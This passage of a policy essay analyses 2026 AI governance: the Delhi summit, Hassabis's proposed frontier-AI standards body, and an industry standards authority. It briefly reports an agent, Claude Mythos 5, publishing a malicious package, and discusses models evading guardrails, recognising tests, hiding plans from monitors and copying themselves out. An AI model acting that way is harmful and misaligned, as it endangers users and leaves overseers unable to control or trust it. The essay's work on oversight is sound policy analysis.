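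A short list does help to decide who must act. If a stranger hijacks a shop's agent, the developer can improve the model while the police look for the stranger. If the agent misbehaves without outside interference, the developer and the owner have to correct it. Neither the police nor the developer is suited to supporting people who lose their jobs. Amodei thinks this support will ultimately require government action, including higher taxes on the wealthy. If such different tasks were on one long list, each organisation could more easily assume that another would deal with them.

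Separate headings can also protect a risk from neglect. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), Cuéllar welcomes the Delhi summit's attention to jobs, families and public services, but says people still don't take loss of control seriously enough. A government might easily overlook that risk in a long list of more familiar problems.

This defence works only if somebody is responsible for what the short list omits. The *International AI Safety Report* could point to the United Nations panel when it narrowed its scope. Responsibility is hardest to assign when competition causes the harm, because no single company can remove the pressure on all the others. Within a country, legislatures and courts can make every company follow the same safety rules and pay for the damage it causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no authority can do this for competing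 countries, so their governments would have to agree on rules and find ways to check each other's compliance.

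## The rules Hassabis asked for and which risk each addresses

In Delhi, Hassabis told the BBC that the AI industry wanted "smart regulation" aimed at the real risks. He told Bloomberg that he wanted international cooperation, or at least "minimum standards" for deploying AI. Neither article includes the specific rules he had in mind. Five months later, on 14 July 2026, he published an essay with a detailed plan.

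### Why both risks cross borders

A minimum standard is a requirement that every country applies, though any country may demand more. Hassabis argued that AI needs one because it is digital and so crosses borders. A hacker in one country can use a model running in a second to attack a hospital in a third. An agent that goes wrong can also reach computers anywhere. Claude Mythos 5, for example, published its malicious package on a site that programmers worldwide use.

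If one country refuses to adopt the rules, the defence against misuse is weakened more than the defence against accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten countries each have a company with an equally good model and the same number of users. Nine of the countries require safeguards that prevent 90% of misuse and 90% of accidents. Accidents fall by 81% overall, because honest users have no reason to seek out the tenth model, but misuse may hardly fall, because anyone the nine companies turn away can go to the tenth. The exception is an accident so severe that a single system could cause lasting harm, since one unregulated company would be enough to cause it.

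### What governments said in Delhi

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation to the summit. He said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was subject to bureaucracies. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) also recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried in Paris to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity". He proposed instead that countries build their own AI on American technology, which The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "real AI sovereignty".

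According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national policy. His position was compatible with minimum standards that each country adopts for itself, but hardly with an international body that enforces them.

The summit's final declaration was weak enough for the United States to sign, although the country had not joined the Paris statement a year earlier. China also signed. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists secure and trusted systems among the declaration's seven pillars, along with others such as economic growth and science. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) quotes the main sentence on such systems, which calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of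 public trust. Security helps against misuse and robustness helps against unintended behaviour, but the sentence mentions neither risk. Daily Sabah found only voluntary initiatives in the declaration, such as pooling research capabilities, and no concrete commitments, so Hassabis did not get the minimum standards he had asked for.

### The standards body he proposed in July

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the US government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a similar policy because he thought it could weaken America's technological lead. The order directs officials to measure models' cyber abilities, but Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that it does not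 compel companies to share anything. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause that bars using the order to create mandatory licensing.

Later that month, the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis called the intervention "a bit of a wake-up call".

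In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States establish a standards body for the most capable models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. AI companies would likewise provide most of the new body's funding, which would have to be enough to hire leading experts and run large-scale tests. Hassabis told Axios that the board should have a majority of independent members, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

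The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The developer would give the body access up to 30 days before release. The body would then test the model, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was at stake. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Developers would also work with the body to fix critical flaws found after release.

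Hassabis wanted the body to revise its tests perhaps every three months. It would first develop them with the companies and later write its own, which it would keep secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. In February he had told the BBC that his company was only one of many. Under his July plan, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

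He told Axios that he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of 2026. This was partly because he thought that within 18 months of the interview, by January 2028, open-source models beyond any government's control could have the cyber abilities then causing alarm and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. The forecast depends on when the leading models gain such abilities and how far behind the open-weight models are. Anthropic's assessment in September 2026 was that its latest models could already help with known kinds of weapon. If open-weight models are a year behind, they will reach that level by about September 2027, so at least the biological part of the forecast is plausible. Hassabis also stressed that the companies' own future models would be dangerous, not just open ones.

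### Which risk each part addresses

| Part of the proposal | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of cyber and biological abilities | Show how much a model could help an attacker | Show how much damage an agent could do by accident | Models below the frontier threshold |
| Tests for deception and for getting around guardrails | Little | Look for the behaviour that makes a system hard to correct | Models that recognise a test |
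| Reasoning that people can read | Little | Lets a monitor notice a bad plan early | Reasoning that omits what matters |
| Watermarks on AI-made images | Make forgeries easier to detect | None | Images from models without watermarks |
| Company security and staff vetting | Hinder thieves and dishonest insiders | Make it harder for a model to copy itself out | Companies that ignore the advice |
| Required pass before US deployment | Keeps a dangerous model from the public | Keeps an unreliable agent from the public | Copies already downloaded; use inside the company |
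| Coordinated slowdown | Gives defenders time | Gives researchers time | Developers who refuse to join |

The plan is firmer on misuse than on loss of control. Hassabis wrote that assessments "should" cover cyber and biological threats, but that tests of agents "could" look for deception. He also described cyber risks as already present and controlling self-improving systems as a problem "on the horizon". Putting misuse first makes sense because testers know more about measuring a model's hacking skill than about detecting deception. But a model could then pass the early tests even though testers had barely examined its most worrying tendencies.

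Open-weight models are the hardest case. Hassabis wanted the same rules for open and closed models from any country, so a compulsory test could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model's parameters. The body could do little about parameters posted from abroad, and nothing about copies already on people's computers. Time is also short. Even if the body had opened on the last day of 2026, it would have had just over a year to prove its tests and get them made compulsory before January 2028.

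The frontier threshold could create another gap. Hassabis wanted to update it as AI improved and exempt every model below it, which would spare startups and universities. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80 in 2026 and 90 in 2027. A new open-weight model that scores 85 would need testing in 2026 but not in 2027, although it would be equally useful to a criminal in either year. The body could close this gap by keeping a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities.

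The review would also miss much of what companies do with a model before they release it. At least two of Anthropic's four break-ins involved models it had not released, so a test shortly before release would have come too late. Google's voluntary Frontier Safety Framework already covers some risky uses inside the company, so the proposed review is narrower on this point. Only the advice on good practice and the possible slowdown would apply to models that stay in-house.

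### Objections and replies

The plan relies on companies to fund the organisation that judges them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which two former government AI officials wrote with a colleague in July, compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. Having a majority of independent board members, which is similar to a FINRA rule, partly addresses the problem. But members' interests can change, and a board that can outvote the companies may still need their money and their permission to see a model. The paper proposes using only money from neutral sources to define what counts as safe, and spending the industry's money on shared testing equipment. This is better than Hassabis's single fund because a company could threaten to withhold equipment but could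 not cut off funding for the people who write the rules.

Other countries may not accept an American body as the judge of a global technology. The Council's writers expect reluctance in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo. Hassabis presented the body as a starting point for shared international standards, and argued that America's economic and technical strength made it well placed to begin. Developers anywhere would have to pass the test to sell in the United States, which is a strong incentive for companies that want American customers but not for those that give their models away or sell them elsewhere. Still, after what Kratsios had said in Delhi, a body that began in Washington probably had a better chance of American support than one that began at the United Nations.

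Thirty days is a long delay for companies that release models every few weeks, but it is short for careful testing. The laboratory trial of novices described earlier took eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. Google released its Gemini 4 models so close together that reviews of successive ones could easily overlap. The Council's writers add that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate from one date means little if the system keeps changing. Hassabis had made a similar point at Stanford. To address this, his plan starts with voluntary tests and revises them often. That is reasonable for a new science, but the first models tested would get the least reliable tests.

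The body could itself become a danger because it would have early access to every leading company's models. According to the Council, this access would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Anyone who broke in could learn how to misuse several models at once. The body could reduce this risk by testing models on the companies' own computers, but it would then depend on the companies even more.

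In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. Hassabis's exemption protects small companies only until they build something good enough to compete. If a review cost a developer $5 million in staff time (an invented figure), that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year and 5% for one earning $100 million. Charging large companies more and helping small ones with the work would solve most of the cost problem. It would not settle Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules, because that depends on how much power the standards body's independent and open-source members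 have.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a government agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would depend less on the industry's goodwill, though it might struggle to match industry salaries.

### What had happened by December 2026

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, based on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. But a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by the US technology publication The Information, links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government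 went further.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing. He also wanted development to slow down, and Hassabis supported him. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

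On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead with the group without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies wanted it to open in late 2026 or the first months of 2027. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, reports of safety incidents and the approval of outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

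Rules on reporting incidents would be a useful addition to the July plan. A common rule could have required Google to report the Gemini break-ins in July, at least to the other developers, who were using similar tests.

In other respects, the September plan was much weaker. Nobody had explained how the body would enforce its standards, and without a law it could not keep a model off the American market. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of that work. 李 reports that the first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, although the standards could cover their models later if they became capable enough. That would exclude many of the models in Hassabis's 18-month forecast. A slowdown would also be harder to defend, because competitors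 who agree to it among themselves look more like Gomez's cartel than competitors who slow down under a public regulator.

By early December, there was no public sign that the new body had opened. It could still meet Hassabis's deadline, but only without the federal supervision he had included in its design. California did have binding rules under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state carries out that law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

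The companies had also made separate promises in Britain. King Charles invited AI leaders, including Hassabis, to Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September, but the executives made no public commitments there (Stan, 2026, *We will not lose control of our destiny*). Negotiations followed, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft signed ten Dumfries House Principles. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles commit developers to a "human-centred approach". That wording is broad enough to cover both of Hassabis's risks, but a company could sign it without giving anyone else access to a model before release.
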